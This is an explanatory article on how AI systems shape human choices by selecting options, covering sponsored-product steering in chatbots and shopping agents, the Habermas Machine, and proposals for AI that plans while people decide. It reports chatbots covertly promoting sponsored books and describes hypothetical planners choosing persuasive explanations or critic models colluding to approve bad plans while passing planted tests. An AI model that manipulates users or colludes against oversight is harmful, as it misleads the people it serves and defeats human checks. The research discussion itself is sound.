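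Whether the assistant gains by hiding products also depends on what the buyer knows about them. If the buyer can tell when the hidden products are better on average than anything on the screen, and will leave to get them, the assistant gains nothing by hiding any. If the buyer knows nothing about them and stays regardless, the assistant does best by showing only the product that earns the most.

These results apply to conversations that narrow a choice step by step, whereas a buyer who sees five product cards can compare them one by one. The evidence on steering buyers through questions is also thin, because *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) tests it on synthetic shoppers, not people.

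### People choosing books with a biased chatbot

Salvi and colleagues tested biased suggestions on 2,012 regular e-book readers, each of whom picked one book to receive afterwards. The software randomly marked a fifth of the books as sponsored, so readers who ignored the promotion would pick a sponsored book about 20 per cent of the time. Some readers used a search page, and others talked to one of five AI models, which showed its suggestions in a row they could swipe through.

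| What the reader used | Picked a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot with instructions to promote them | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Same, plus a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot with instructions to promote them covertly | 40.7% | 9.5% |

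The detection score is the share of the books a reader named as promoted that were actually sponsored. Readers who noticed no bias score zero.

Putting sponsored books first had little effect. The 26.8 per cent is above chance, but not reliably different from the search page's 22.4. Changing the model's instructions while keeping the same layout added 34 points (second and third rows). An assistant that both selects and describes the options gets most of its influence here from the descriptions.

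The models wrote on average 67 more words about each sponsored book than about the others. They also tended to describe the other books flatly or with warnings. Readers were more likely to pick a sponsored book in conversations where the models did more of this, and it predicted their choices better than praise did. But the models decided when to do it, so other features of those conversations may explain part of the link.

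Labels and a warning lowered the share by only 5.7 percentage points, a difference that could be due to chance. Without them, 22 per cent of readers noticed bias in the chatbot that promoted products.

It is harder to tell how much the readers lost. Before learning about the promotion, they could swap their book for $1, and between 30 and 39 per cent kept it, with no reliable difference between groups. After the researchers explained the promotion, the share who kept their book fell by about 5 percentage points in the groups with a promoting chatbot. Salvi and colleagues conclude that the chatbots created genuine conviction. But most readers in every group preferred a dollar to a book from a catalogue with an average price of $7.40, so the test may be too crude to detect a loss. It also couldn't detect whether the chatbot had changed what readers wanted.

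In this experiment, the researchers told the models to promote certain books, but a light hint can be enough. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) reports Wu and colleagues' finding that most of 23 leading models, when softly nudged, recommended a sponsored flight at about twice the price. The paper also tested short requests that users can make to counter this. The best one cut sponsored recommendations by a factor of 47 across ten open models, and to zero in two OpenAI models. Most of Salvi's readers noticed no bias, so they would have had no reason to make such a request.

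### AI agents that do the buying

Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, had AI agents shop in a mock online store that showed eight products in two rows of four. The researchers randomly varied the products' positions, prices, ratings and badges. The agents were Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which newer models have since replaced.

Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini all preferred products in the top row, but each favoured different columns. The study estimates that, given eight identical products, Claude would buy the one in the bottom right corner 4.5 per cent of the time and one in the middle of the top row about a quarter of the time. For Claude and GPT-4.1, moving a product up a row offset roughly a doubling of its price, but for Gemini it offset only a 17 per cent increase. Telling the agents to ignore position made little difference.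 An update to Gemini switched its preference from the bottom row to the top, so a seller could lose sales without changing anything.

A "Sponsored" tag slightly reduced the agents' chance of selecting a product, from 10 per cent to between 7.9 and 8.9 per cent. An "Overall Pick" badge, which the platform awards, raised the same 10 per cent chance to between 20 and 43 per cent. The platform can therefore still steer an AI buyer that is less likely to choose sponsored products.

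Position bias varies a great deal between tests. Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, showed agents two products at a time. The agents chose the first-listed product in 56.3 per cent of 14,976 trials, and in about 65 per cent when they had little other basis for choosing. In *Advertising to Agents* (2026), where agents picked between two software tools with neutral descriptions, models from OpenAI and DeepSeek chose the first-listed tool 80 to 97 per cent of the time, while Claude did so 21 per cent. In a song-choosing task in *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026), most AI models showed little position bias and humans showed more.

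Buecheler and colleagues also measured the effect of sellers' claims, such as "chosen by over 10,000 customers", by raising the price of the product with the claim until the agent picked it only half the time. At equal prices, the agent picked the product with the claim in at least 95 per cent of trials for each of six kinds of wording. But the price increase needed to reduce that to half ranged from 1.6 to 21.4 per cent, or from $1.60 to $21.40 on a $100 pair of headphones.

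The order in which offers arrive can matter more than their place on a page. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), a Microsoft-led project, simulated markets where AI agents bought from other AI agents that represented restaurants and contractors. The leading models chose about evenly among three identical businesses, whatever their order in the search results. But the agents accepted the first offer to arrive 60 to 100 per cent of the time and the third almost never. Bansal and colleagues estimated that the first offer had a 10- to 30-fold advantage. Restaurants in such a market might therefore gain more by replying faster than by improving their food.

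Taking the first offer does the customer no harm if all the offers are equally good. But when a search returned 100 businesses instead of three, the customers' total benefit (the value of correct orders minus the prices paid) fell by 4.3 per cent with GPT-4o, 44 per cent with GPT-5 on minimal reasoning and 65 per cent with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses, however many the search returned. A rule that requires a longer menu can therefore leave buyers worse off if agents like these do the choosing.

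### Whether buyers go elsewhere

Competition among assistants could in theory protect buyers even if no single assistant is on their side. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (2025) models a user who can talk to several AI advisers, each with its own aims, and studies how competition among them can give the user the benefits of a perfectly aligned adviser. Consulting a second assistant can help because different models often recommend different products. In Allouah and colleagues' store, Claude chose one Fitbit model 45 per cent of the time, while the other two agents chose it about 25 per cent of the time. But if every assistant's owner earns more from expensive products, the assistants share the same bias and comparing them may not help much.

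The threat of leaving also works only if buyers suspect they are missing something better, and there is little evidence on how often they check. Tannenbaum (2026), in *Purchase Advice and Observable Buyer Responses in Real AI Conversations*, examined 67 conversations about purchases, mostly hotels and travel. The assistant offered options or places to buy in 52 of them. The user sent another message about the purchase in only 18 of the 67, and one user rejected the suggestions as too expensive and too far away. The other 49 conversations end there, so it is unknown whether those users bought what the assistant suggested, went to a rival or gave up. Tannenbaum's company, which sells advice on visibility in AI answers, selected the sample.

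Tannenbaum cites a July 2026 survey of American adults in which 57.5 per cent of those who used AI at least occasionally had bought something on a chatbot's recommendation. The same share had decided against a purchase because of a chatbot. Neither figure measures how often a single conversation changes a purchase decision. If each conversation independently had an 8 per cent chance of leading to a purchase, about 57 per cent of people would have bought something after ten conversations. The figures also don't measure how many people compared the chatbot's advice with another source.

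People who buy from a Shopify merchant through ChatGPT can easily check the product they picked, because they complete the purchase in the merchant's own online store, where they can read the product page. This doesn't let them check the products the assistant left out, but they can ask again. *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (2026), an audit based on 117 real product queries, notes that repeated requests can return different products. This variation isn't necessarily a steering strategy like the one Banchio and colleagues describe, because language models' answers normally vary by chance.

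The same sellers may still reach a buyer who switches from one company to another. Hale (2026) reports in *More ads are coming to ChatGPT as Amazon signs new OpenAI deal* that OpenAI opened ChatGPT's ads to Amazon's advertisers in September 2026. A seller can therefore pay to reach the same person on both ChatGPT and Amazon.

Salvi and colleagues' experiment can't show whether readers would have looked elsewhere, because the researchers asked them not to look up the books online. Repeating the experiment without that restriction would show how many readers leave the chatbot to check its advice. Letting readers exchange their book for free after seeing the full search results would also measure their loss better than offering them one dollar.

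## The Habermas Machine: AI-written statements put to a vote

People who need a joint statement must all choose from the same list, whereas a shopper who dislikes an assistant's suggestions can leave on their own. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues tested a system that writes candidate statements for a group to vote on in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024). They built it at Google DeepMind and named it the Habermas Machine after the theorist Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that rational people deliberating under ideal conditions will agree.

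### From five opinions to one statement

Groups of about five people considered questions such as "should we lower the voting age to 16?" Each person communicated only with the system, as people do with a mediator who meets each side privately. Each question took about 15 minutes.

1. Each person writes an opinion, on average 65 words long.
2. A large language model reads all the opinions and writes 16 candidate statements for the group.
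3. A smaller model reads each person's opinion and predicts how that person would rank the 16.
4. The system holds a simulated vote with the predicted rankings and keeps only the winner. It repeats steps 2 to 4 until it has four winners.
5. The group sees those four statements and ranks them in a real vote.
6. Each person privately criticises the winning statement. The system writes revised statements by the same method, the group votes again, and everyone then chooses between the original winner and the revised one.

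Both kinds of vote use the Schulze method, which picks the Condorcet winner if there is one and settles majority cycles, like the one among Ann, Bob and Cleo, by a fixed rule. It also keeps copies of a statement from splitting its vote.

### What the experiments found

In all, 5,734 adults in the United Kingdom took part. To compare the system with people, Tessler and colleagues formed 75 groups of six and made one member of each the mediator, who earned a bonus for each statement the group preferred. The others chose the AI system's statement 56 per cent of the time and the mediator's 44 per cent. The mediators were ordinary participants with brief training, so the result doesn't show that the system outperforms professional mediators.

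The system also left groups less divided. The researchers measured agreement as the gap between the percentages of a group on each side of a question, so a four-to-one split scores 60. On average the gap grew by about eight points. One person changing sides in a group of five can move it by 40, so the average change is equivalent to one person changing sides in every fifth group. In one set of groups, the share that agreed unanimously rose from 22.8 to 38.6 per cent. People who only read each other's opinions didn't move closer together. But people also converged in rounds where they preferred the human mediator's statement, so the benefit may come from mediation rather than AI.

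The experiments ran in 2023 on Chinchilla, a language model from 2022, so they are weak evidence of how well a current model would write. Later researchers have changed the design. *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* (2025) builds fairness into the choice of each successive piece of text, instead of holding a vote on finished statements. *Habermolt* (2026) has AI representatives deliberate for people, because the time people have to read and write still limits mediated discussions.

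### 128 statements written, eight shown

Chooi, Gölz and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives*, ask whether 16 candidates in each simulated vote and four in the real one are enough to find common ground. The Habermas Machine runs four simulated votes with 16 candidates each, so it writes 64 statements and shows the group four. The revision brings the totals to 128 written and eight shown, leaving 120 that the group never sees. The group also cannot reject all four statements on a ballot, so one wins even if people rate them all badly.

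Most of the control lies in the simulated vote. When Tessler and colleagues removed parts of the system, they found that the simulated vote contributed most to how strongly people endorsed the result. The vote removes statements that people would probably have liked less, which both helps the group and gives the vote power over it.

The model that writes the statements matters too. *habermas machine*, an explainer on the forum LessWrong, describes a session on compulsory voting in which the winning statement proposed that the government encourage turnout without coercion, a compromise no participant had raised. But the designers did nothing to vary the candidates beyond blocking exact duplicates, as Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, so the four statements on a ballot may all be versions of the same position.

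### One misread voter

A simulated vote counts everyone equally, but that doesn't help people whose votes it predicts wrongly. In an invented example, five people discuss the voting age. Some statements would keep it at 18 (Keep), some would try 16 in local elections (Trial), and some would lower it to 16 everywhere (Lower).

| Person | Real ranking | Predicted ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Fay | Keep, Trial, Lower | Same |
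| Gus | Keep, Trial, Lower | Same |
| Hana | Trial, Keep, Lower | Same |
| Ivan | Lower, Trial, Keep | Same |
| Jo | Lower, Trial, Keep | Lower, Keep, Trial |

Trial beats both Keep and Lower by three votes to two under the real rankings. But the model gets one thing wrong, Jo's second choice, so Keep beats Trial by three to two in the simulated vote. If the model misreads Jo's opinion this way each time, all four statements that reach the group will be versions of Keep. The real vote can't correct this, because Trial isn't on the ballot.

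Random mistakes would do less harm. If the model predicted Jo's vote wrongly one time in five, and the mistakes were independent, it would get all four votes wrong in only about one question in 600. A model does more harm if it regularly misreads the same kind of person. As examples, Tessler and colleagues name people from under-represented groups, people who struggle to put their views into words, and speakers of non-standard English. They suggest showing participants their predicted votes and letting them correct mistakes. Jo can ask for a trial again in her critique, but the same model has to interpret it.

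The system already collects some evidence of such errors, because people rank the four statements they see. An auditor could compare those rankings with the predictions, separately for each group of people. Adding one randomly chosen loser from the simulated vote to each ballot would also test predictions about statements people normally don't see.

### A veto for minorities

Even with accurate predictions, the Schulze method lets a slight majority override everyone else. Chooi and colleagues imagine an AI model that writes 99 neutral statements and one that insults a minority. If voters see the neutral ones as interchangeable and slightly more than half prefer the insult, the insult wins.

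They propose the proportional veto core, an idea from the economist Hervé Moulin. A group T out of n voters can block a statement if its members all prefer a large enough share of the alternatives to it, namely more than

1 − |T|/n

of them. A group of 30 per cent needs to agree on more than 70 per cent of the alternatives. The core consists of the statements that no group can block. Because an AI model can write endless alternatives, Chooi and colleagues measure shares by how often it would write each kind of statement, and allow a small margin of error, ε.

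In the voting-age example, suppose the model writes Keep 30 per cent of the time, Trial 40 per cent and Lower 30 per cent, and people don't care which version of each they get. Ivan and Jo are 40 per cent of the group and both prefer 70 per cent of the statements to Keep, so they can block it. Fay, Gus and Hana can block Lower, which leaves Trial as the only option that no one can block.

Now suppose the model writes Keep 70 per cent of the time, Trial 20 and Lower 10. Ivan and Jo can't block Keep because they prefer only 30 per cent of the statements to it, but Fay and Gus prefer 70 per cent to Trial, which is enough to block it. Only Keep survives, although nobody's preferences have changed. The veto limits the majority's power but gives more power to whoever sets how often the model writes each kind of statement. Chooi and colleagues accept that voters would have to find this mix broadly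 acceptable, and suggest building it by, for example, having the model write from the point of view of randomly chosen voters.

They also prove how many statements a process must sample. Halving the margin of error takes roughly four times as many statements, so 16 may be too few for a strong guarantee. In simulations, the Schulze method sometimes chose statements that large groups could have blocked.

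### A list that is fair to groups

Fish, Gölz and colleagues (*Generative Social Choice*, 2023) combine the mathematics of voting with AI models to produce a short list of statements, each for a different part of the population, rather than one statement everyone can accept. They point out that the 2016 Brexit referendum offered only the status quo or a clean break, though an option in between might have had much more support.

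Their guarantee, balanced justified representation, covers n people and a list of k statements. A list meets it if someone can assign each person one statement, with about n/k people to each, so that no group has a justified complaint. Let uᵢ(α) be the rating that person i gives statement α, and ω(i) the statement assigned to person i. A group S has a justified complaint if there is some statement α, on the list or not, and some rating θ for which

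- |S| ≥ n/k,
- uᵢ(α) ≥ θ for everyone in S, and
- uᵢ(ω(i)) < θ for everyone in S.

The group is large enough to deserve a statement, and there is one that all its members would rate at least θ, but each of them got a statement they rate below θ.

Suppose 100 residents are discussing traffic in their town centre, and the council wants five statements, so each statement represents 20 people. Sixty residents want to ban cars, 25 want more parking and 15 want free buses. They rate statements from 0 to 6, giving 6 to their own position and 0 to the others.

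If all five statements call for a ban, the 25 who want parking have a justified complaint. Replacing one of the five with a statement about parking satisfies 20 of them. The other five and the 15 who want buses are each left with a statement they rate 0. The bus supporters are too few to have a justified complaint on their own. But if all 20 would give a 3 to free buses from car parks at the edge of town, they have a justified complaint together, and the list has to include that statement, along with three for a ban and one for parking. If nobody had thought of the compromise, the list without it would have looked fair.

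Fish and colleagues' process finds such a list in five rounds. It first asks an AI model for the statement whose 20th-highest rating among the 100 residents is as high as possible, and assigns it to the 20 who rate it highest. It then repeats this with the remaining 80, 60, 40 and 20 residents. In the example, the first four rounds produce the three statements for a ban and the one for parking, and the last produces the compromise.

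To prove this, suppose a group of at least 20 people would all rate some statement α at θ or higher, and consider the first of them to receive a statement. When the model chose that statement, the whole group was still waiting, so it could have returned α. It must therefore have returned a statement at least as good, which all 20 people who received it rate at θ or higher. At least one of those 20 belongs to the group, so the group has no justified complaint.

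### What the guarantee needs from the AI

The proof assumes that the AI model can predict without error how anyone would rate any statement and can always find the best possible statement for a set of people. The model must also consider enough people at once. With 100 people and five statements, no process can guarantee a fair list if the model can write for at most 16 people at a time, however often the process uses it. Fish and colleagues think real opinions have enough structure for a process to work from random samples, even for a whole country.

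The researchers tested the process on abortion policy in August 2024, using OpenAI's GPT-4o. It wrote five statements from the views of 100 Americans, and another 100 then rated them. The researchers assigned each rater one of the statements, and 84 said theirs captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally". The figure was 78 for a list that GPT-4o wrote in one go.

The researchers also looked for groups with a justified complaint, which would need 20 members. The largest potential group had five, compared with nine for the list written in one go. But they could test each list only against the statements on the other, and no survey can check the guarantee for every possible statement it covers.

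The model's predictions were off by an average of 0.93 points on the seven-point scale. Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia (2025), in *Generative Social Choice*, worked out how much such errors weaken the guarantee. If predictions can be wrong by up to β points, and the statements the model writes can fall up to δ points short of the best, a group may miss out on a statement that all its members would rate up to 2β + δ points higher. If β and δ are both 1, that is three points, half the distance from the bottom of the scale to the top. They prove that no process can do better against errors of this kind. Because β is the largest error, it can be well above the 0.93 average.

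When the model fails to find the statements with the most support, a group must be larger to have grounds for complaint. If the model's statements have only 80 per cent of the support that the best ones would have, a group needs 25 members instead of 20 for the guarantee to apply.

Boehmer and colleagues also let statements differ in length. If nine people hold one view and one person holds the opposite, a list with one sentence for each view would suggest an even split. Their version gives the nine people's view nine-tenths of the words. In tests on drug reviews and residents' ideas for Bowling Green, Kentucky, between 5 and 19 per cent of the alternative statements they sampled gave some group a justified complaint. GPT-4o supplied the ratings in these tests, so even these figures depend on predictions.

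Fish and colleagues suggest a safeguard they call "trust, but verify". Participants would vote on one another's statements as well as the AI-written list, and adopt the list only if none of their own statements revealed a justified complaint. This protects participants if the model ignores what they proposed. In the traffic example, the safeguard would help the last 20 residents only if one of them had thought of the car parks.

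### Whether consensus hides dissent

The Habermas Machine is designed to write statements that people will endorse, and critics worry that this plays down disagreement. According to *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026), Volpe objects that Habermas never argued that deliberation should aim at consensus. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tested 18 language models on summaries of 3,000 opinions and found that they tended to under-represent minority views.

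On average, the Habermas Machine gave minorities at least as much influence as their share of the group. Tessler and colleagues placed each opinion and statement on a line from "disagree" to "agree" and estimated how much each side influenced the result. Minorities made up 29 per cent of their groups, and their weight was 0.29 in the first statements and 0.36 in those written after the critiques. These are averages, so minorities in some groups may still have had no influence. Tessler and colleagues also argue that a statement can record a disagreement in a way that people accept as fair. But the system will write such statements only if people tend to rank them highly.

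Larger groups may make the problem worse. Tessler and colleagues warn that a system seeking wide endorsement among many people could produce short, bland statements. They suggest dividing 1,000 residents into 100 tables of ten, finding common ground at each table, then within each cluster of ten tables, and finally among the ten clusters. But if each stage followed its majority, 216 residents could decide the outcome, with six at each of six tables in six of the ten clusters. Whoever assigned the seats would then have considerable agenda control.

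The statements may also change what people want, which chooser's loss can't measure. In an online assembly of 200 people chosen to represent the British population, support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39 to 51 per cent. Tessler and colleagues checked whether views moved in the direction the AI's statements leaned. They found a link in that direction, but it was weak enough to be due to chance.

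### Who writes the question

Tessler and colleagues chose the questions before participants wrote any opinions. They wrote 175 examples, had Chinchilla generate 10,000 more questions from them, and kept about 5,500 after vetting to avoid questions that might provoke offensive comments. That is sensible in an experiment, but in a real assembly the same filter could remove the subjects that people most need to argue about.

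The instructions to the AI can also settle questions before people discuss them. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) gives the prompt for another system that writes consensus statements. The prompt tells the model to count the opinions and respect the majority's decision. This rules out letting a large minority block a proposal, even if some participants think it should be able to.

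Polis and Remesh, two online platforms for public consultation, let participants supply more of the options. *The New Mathematics of Democracy* (2026) describes how people on these platforms write short statements and rate one another's. A resident who wants free buses can therefore propose them without relying on a model to generate the idea, but only if the organisers have asked about traffic.

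## Plans to have AI propose and people choose

The Habermas Machine writes statements, and people vote on them. Some researchers have suggested a similar division of work to keep far more capable AI systems safe. The system would only suggest plans, and people would decide which, if any, to carry out.

### Karnofsky's tool AI

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued for this in 2012 in a critique of the Singularity Institute, a non-profit that worked on the dangers of advanced AI. The forum post *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2* reprints the argument. Karnofsky thought the institute had assumed that advanced AI would be an agent, which acts to achieve a goal, and had neglected the possibility that it could be a tool. His example was Google Maps, which scores possible routes by factors such as distance and likely traffic and displays the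 best one. Users who don't like the route can change some settings to see another. Google Maps isn't trying to achieve anything through the user's choice, so Karnofsky saw no reason for it to trick anyone.

Both kinds of program begin by calculating which action would score highest on some measure. An agent then carries out that action, while a tool reports it, along with its likely effects and other actions that score well. Karnofsky argued that programmers can separate the calculating from the acting in nearly all modern software, and probably could in very capable AI too. In an exchange with the programmer Jaan Tallinn, he sketched the tool as a short program:

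1. Turn the user's request into a way of scoring outcomes.
2. Go through the list of all possible actions, predict the outcome of each and score it.
3. Keep the action with the highest score.
4. Report that action and its predicted consequences to the user.

The program reports only one action, so it makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer, as Oregon's school boards did. It also needs a list of all possible actions before it starts, so whoever supplies that list determines which options it can propose.

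Karnofsky answered some likely objections. One was that a tool would have to gather data, which is a kind of action. He replied that the tool could work with the data it had and suggest gathering more. Another was that people would build agents anyway, to gain power before their rivals did. He thought the remedy was security measures to stop people from launching unsafe agents.

### Yudkowsky's reply

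Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the institute, answered in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (2012). Much of the reply is about dangers other than the menu. He argued that building a safe tool would take much the same expertise as building a safe agent, because both need a model of the world and a correct understanding of what the user wants. He also argued that a program that couldn't rewrite its own code would avoid only some of the problems.

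He also pointed out that most software acts without asking. Cars adjust their fuel mixture, and trading programs place orders within microseconds, because consulting a person would take too much time or effort, or add too little. This is a reason to doubt that people would stick to Karnofsky's design, though not a flaw in the design itself. Anthropic's switch to auto mode for its coding agent is an example of moving away from such a design.

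Other parts of the reply do concern which options people see. Google Maps doesn't check every possible route. Yudkowsky explained that a program like it might use a shortcut such as weighted A*, a search method that guarantees only that the route it finds is within a known factor of the best one. If the factor is 1.5 and the best route takes 40 minutes, the program may show one that takes an hour. Even if it predicts every route's time perfectly, the route it shows depends on the details of the search method.

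Harder problems leave more room for this. Anyone can count the moves in a solution to a Rubik's Cube, but it took about 30 years of mathematics and programming to find a method that solves every position in 20 moves or fewer, and even that method doesn't always find the shortest solution. Yudkowsky expected a very capable planner to give, at best, a good answer shaped by both the user's aims and the kinds of plans its method produces easily. People never get to consider the better plans it misses, so these omissions are non-decisions, though nobody intended them.

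People may also be unable to check the plans they do see. A chess program may choose a move by searching billions of positions, too many for a person to review. If a program proposes a DNA sequence for a protein meant to cure cancer, people may not even be able to verify that the protein will fold as predicted. Programmers could have the program favour plans that people understand, but it would then choose explanations by their effect on the reader. If it scored explanations only by their results, a false one that led people to a result the program rated as good could score higher than an accurate one.

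Yudkowsky tried to describe what is gained when a person approves an AI's suggestion, but admitted he hadn't got far. The example of the chooser with options A to E suggests a partial answer: the person can rule out whatever they recognise as worse than the status quo. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) describes the limit of this using economists' distinction between formal authority, the right to decide, and real authority, which goes to whoever controls information and initiative. A system that proposes the options and frames the trade-offs can therefore gain real authority even if managers still sign off every decision.

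### Drexler's open agency

In 2023 Eric Drexler, of the Centre for the Governance of AI, proposed an "open agency", which splits the work among several systems. Suppose a company wants to build a factory. Generative models draft different plans to fit its goals and budget, and other models compare and criticise them. People use these comparisons and criticisms to choose a plan. Separate systems then carry it out in small steps, each with a budget and a schedule, while others monitor the results so that people can revise the plan.

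Drexler expects people to have several plans to choose from because a generative model can answer the same request in many ways, and users already discard most of what such models produce. He expects separate roles to keep people in charge because a single agent can keep its plan to itself, whereas a planner that relies on other systems has to write its plan down. People can then reject the plan if it is badly explained. Small steps also limit the harm from a mistake. He accepts that a single agent is fine for narrow tasks such as driving.

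But he separates only the roles, and says that large models could perform any or all of them. If one model drafts the plans, criticises them and monitors the work, its blind spots may affect every stage. The plans may also be versions of the same idea, like the statements on a Habermas Machine ballot.

### Whether different systems miss the same things

Using models from several companies is of limited help, because they often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared how 71 models on one leaderboard answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent if they had picked wrong answers at random. For 349 models on a second leaderboard, the figures were 42 and 13 per cent. The errors of more accurate models were more alike,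 even when the models came from different companies.

This also weakens the critics. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to grade the others, less accurate models looked better than they were, because the grader accepted any wrong answer that matched its own.

Kim and colleagues also simulated employers who each used a randomly chosen model to rank the same applicants, then interviewed the top quarter. With 20 employers, about 20 per cent of applicants got no interview, compared with 0.3 per cent if the rankings had been unrelated. Some of these people were presumably a poor fit, so leaving them out wasn't always a mistake. But the simulation shows that an option can be missing from 20 lists for much the same reason.

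Forecasts have the same problem. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports that the errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 questions were correlated at 0.74 to 0.82, though the models may have seen some of the answers in training.

Plans have no single right answer, and the evidence on open-ended requests is more disputed. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) had 25 models answer each request 50 times. If each model had its own style and ideas, the 50 most similar answers would all have come from one model, but on average they came from about eight. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) reply in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that answers to the same request look alike partly because they are about the same thing. Between 20 and 32 per cent of pairs of answers that expressed different ideas passed the earlier paper's threshold for similarity. They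 also found that better prompts reliably produce more varied answers, though they leave open whether the hivemind is real. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) argues that any such finding depends on how much agreement we would expect from independent models, and on which models and questions we compare.

A company that wants varied plans should probably start by asking for them, which takes little effort. It should be more careful about relying on a second model to catch the first one's mistakes.

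Collusion would be harder to deal with than shared blind spots, and Drexler doesn't discuss it. If the planners' and critics' aims were closer to each other's than to the company's, the critics could knowingly approve a bad plan. Testers can look for blind spots by planting an error, but colluding critics might catch the planted error and still approve bad plans in real use.

### A rule fixed in advance

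A person who depends on a single AI system can still limit it. Kleinberg and Kleinberg (2018), in *Delegated Search Approximates Efficient Search*, study a chooser who can't search for solutions and an agent who can. The agent's interests may be very different from the chooser's. Before the search starts, the chooser announces a rule, such as "I will accept only solutions worth at least 5 to me". The agent then looks at a known number of solutions and proposes one, which the chooser accepts or rejects.

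Suppose an AI system finds two plans, each equally likely to be worth 0, 5 or 10 to the chooser. The AI gains most from the plans that are worth least to the chooser, but gains nothing if the chooser rejects its proposal.

| How the chooser decides | Average value to the chooser |
|---|---|
| Sees both plans and takes the better one | 7.2 |
| Accepts whatever the AI proposes | 2.8 |
| Accepts only plans worth at least 5 | 6.1 |
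| Accepts only plans worth 10 | 5.6 |

Kleinberg and Kleinberg proved that a rule of this kind can always secure at least half of what the chooser would get by seeing everything the agent found. Their method sets the minimum acceptable value so that the best plan meets it about half the time. Here that means accepting only plans worth 10, since at least one of the two is worth 10 in five cases out of nine. Also accepting plans worth 5 does better in this example, but their method's guarantee holds for any distribution of values.

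To see why it works, let θ be the bar. For each plan, take the average amount by which it exceeds θ, counting zero when it falls short, and let S be the sum of these amounts. The best plan is worth on average at most θ + S. The rule gives the chooser at least

½θ + ½S

The first half comes from the even chance that some plan clears the bar. The second half comes from the chance that no other plan clears it, which is at least even for each plan. If a plan is the only one that clears the bar, the AI has to propose it or get nothing.

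No rule can guarantee the chooser more than half of what they would get on average by seeing every plan. Suppose the AI has one plan that is always worth 1 and another that has a 1% chance of being worth 100 and is otherwise worth nothing, and it prefers the first. A chooser who sees both gets 1.99 on average. If the rule accepts plans worth 1, the AI always proposes the first plan and the chooser gets 1. If the rule accepts only plans worth more than 1, the chooser gets 100 one time in a hundred, which also averages 1.

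The guarantee rises to about 63 per cent if a plan's value to the AI is unrelated to its value to the chooser. If the chooser can also see what the AI gains, the guarantee approaches 75 per cent as the number of plans grows, because the chooser can require more of plans that benefit the AI more. Kleinberg and Kleinberg also proved that a more elaborate exchange with the agent can't do better than the best rule for a single proposal. In this model, asking the AI for a longer list therefore doesn't help a chooser who already uses the best rule.

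The assumptions are demanding. The chooser has to know roughly how good plans tend to be, how many the AI looked at, and what the proposed plan is worth, and Yudkowsky doubted that people could judge the last of these. The chooser also has to stick to the rule. If the bar is 8 and the AI proposes a plan worth 6, accepting it beats getting nothing, but an AI that expects the chooser to give in will keep proposing plans worth 6. The rule guarantees only a share of the value of the best plan the AI found, so it helps little if the AI looked at only two poor plans.

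*Delegated Online Search* (2022) considers options that arrive one at a time, so the chooser must accept or refuse each proposal before the next option appears. If the agent may make k proposals as n options go by, the share the chooser can count on may shrink to roughly k/n. An AI agent that asks for approval during a task, after earlier options are gone, may be closer to this case.

### Rival proposers and rival advisers

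Adding a second proposer can reduce how much the chooser needs to know to set a good rule. Hajiaghayi, Rezaei and Shin (2023), in *Delegating to Multiple Agents*, consider proposers who each gain only if the chooser picks their own proposal, like researchers applying for a grant. If the proposers know what the others have found, the chooser gets at least the value of the second-best proposer's best option. Suppose three AI systems' best plans are worth 9, 7 and 4. The first system has to propose a plan worth at least 7, or the second can beat it. The chooser doesn't need to know how good plans usually are. Competition is less reliable when the proposers don't know what the others have found. If they also differ in ability, or their interests are linked to the chooser's, they may all propose the plan that is worst for the chooser.

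In *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, Collina and colleagues study AI systems that advise a person without proposing options. In their example, a doctor consults AI advisers sponsored by drug companies. Each adviser's goals are for the patient to do well and for the doctor to prescribe its sponsor's drug. In an invented version of this example, each adviser adds 6 points to the value of its sponsor's drug.

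| Drug | Worth to the doctor | To P's adviser | To Q's adviser | To R's adviser | Advisers' average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 8 | 14 | 8 | 8 | 10 |
| Q | 6 | 6 | 12 | 6 | 8 |
| R | 3 | 3 | 3 | 9 | 5 |

None of the advisers values the drugs as the doctor does, but the average of their values for each drug is always the doctor's value plus 2. Suppose the doctor is about to prescribe Q. If the doctor changed to P, P's adviser would gain 8 points, R's would gain 2 and Q's would lose 4. Their net gain would be 6, three times the doctor's gain of 2. Whenever the doctor would gain from a change, at least one adviser would gain too, and that adviser does better by telling the doctor what it knows. The doctor therefore can't keep prescribing Q when P is better.

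In general, let u be the chooser's value for an action in a given situation and Uᵢ the value to adviser i. The condition is that there are weights wᵢ, none of them negative and adding up to 1, and a constant c for which

|w₁U₁ + … + wₖUₖ + c − u| ≤ ε

for every action and situation. When no adviser can gain by changing its approach alone, the chooser does at least as well as with a perfectly aligned adviser, minus 2ε. If all three advisers instead earned 3 points from Q and nothing from the other drugs, they would all value Q at 9 and P at 8. None of them would gain by making the case for P, and the doctor would lose 2. The smallest possible ε is then 1.5, so the theorem limits the loss to 3.

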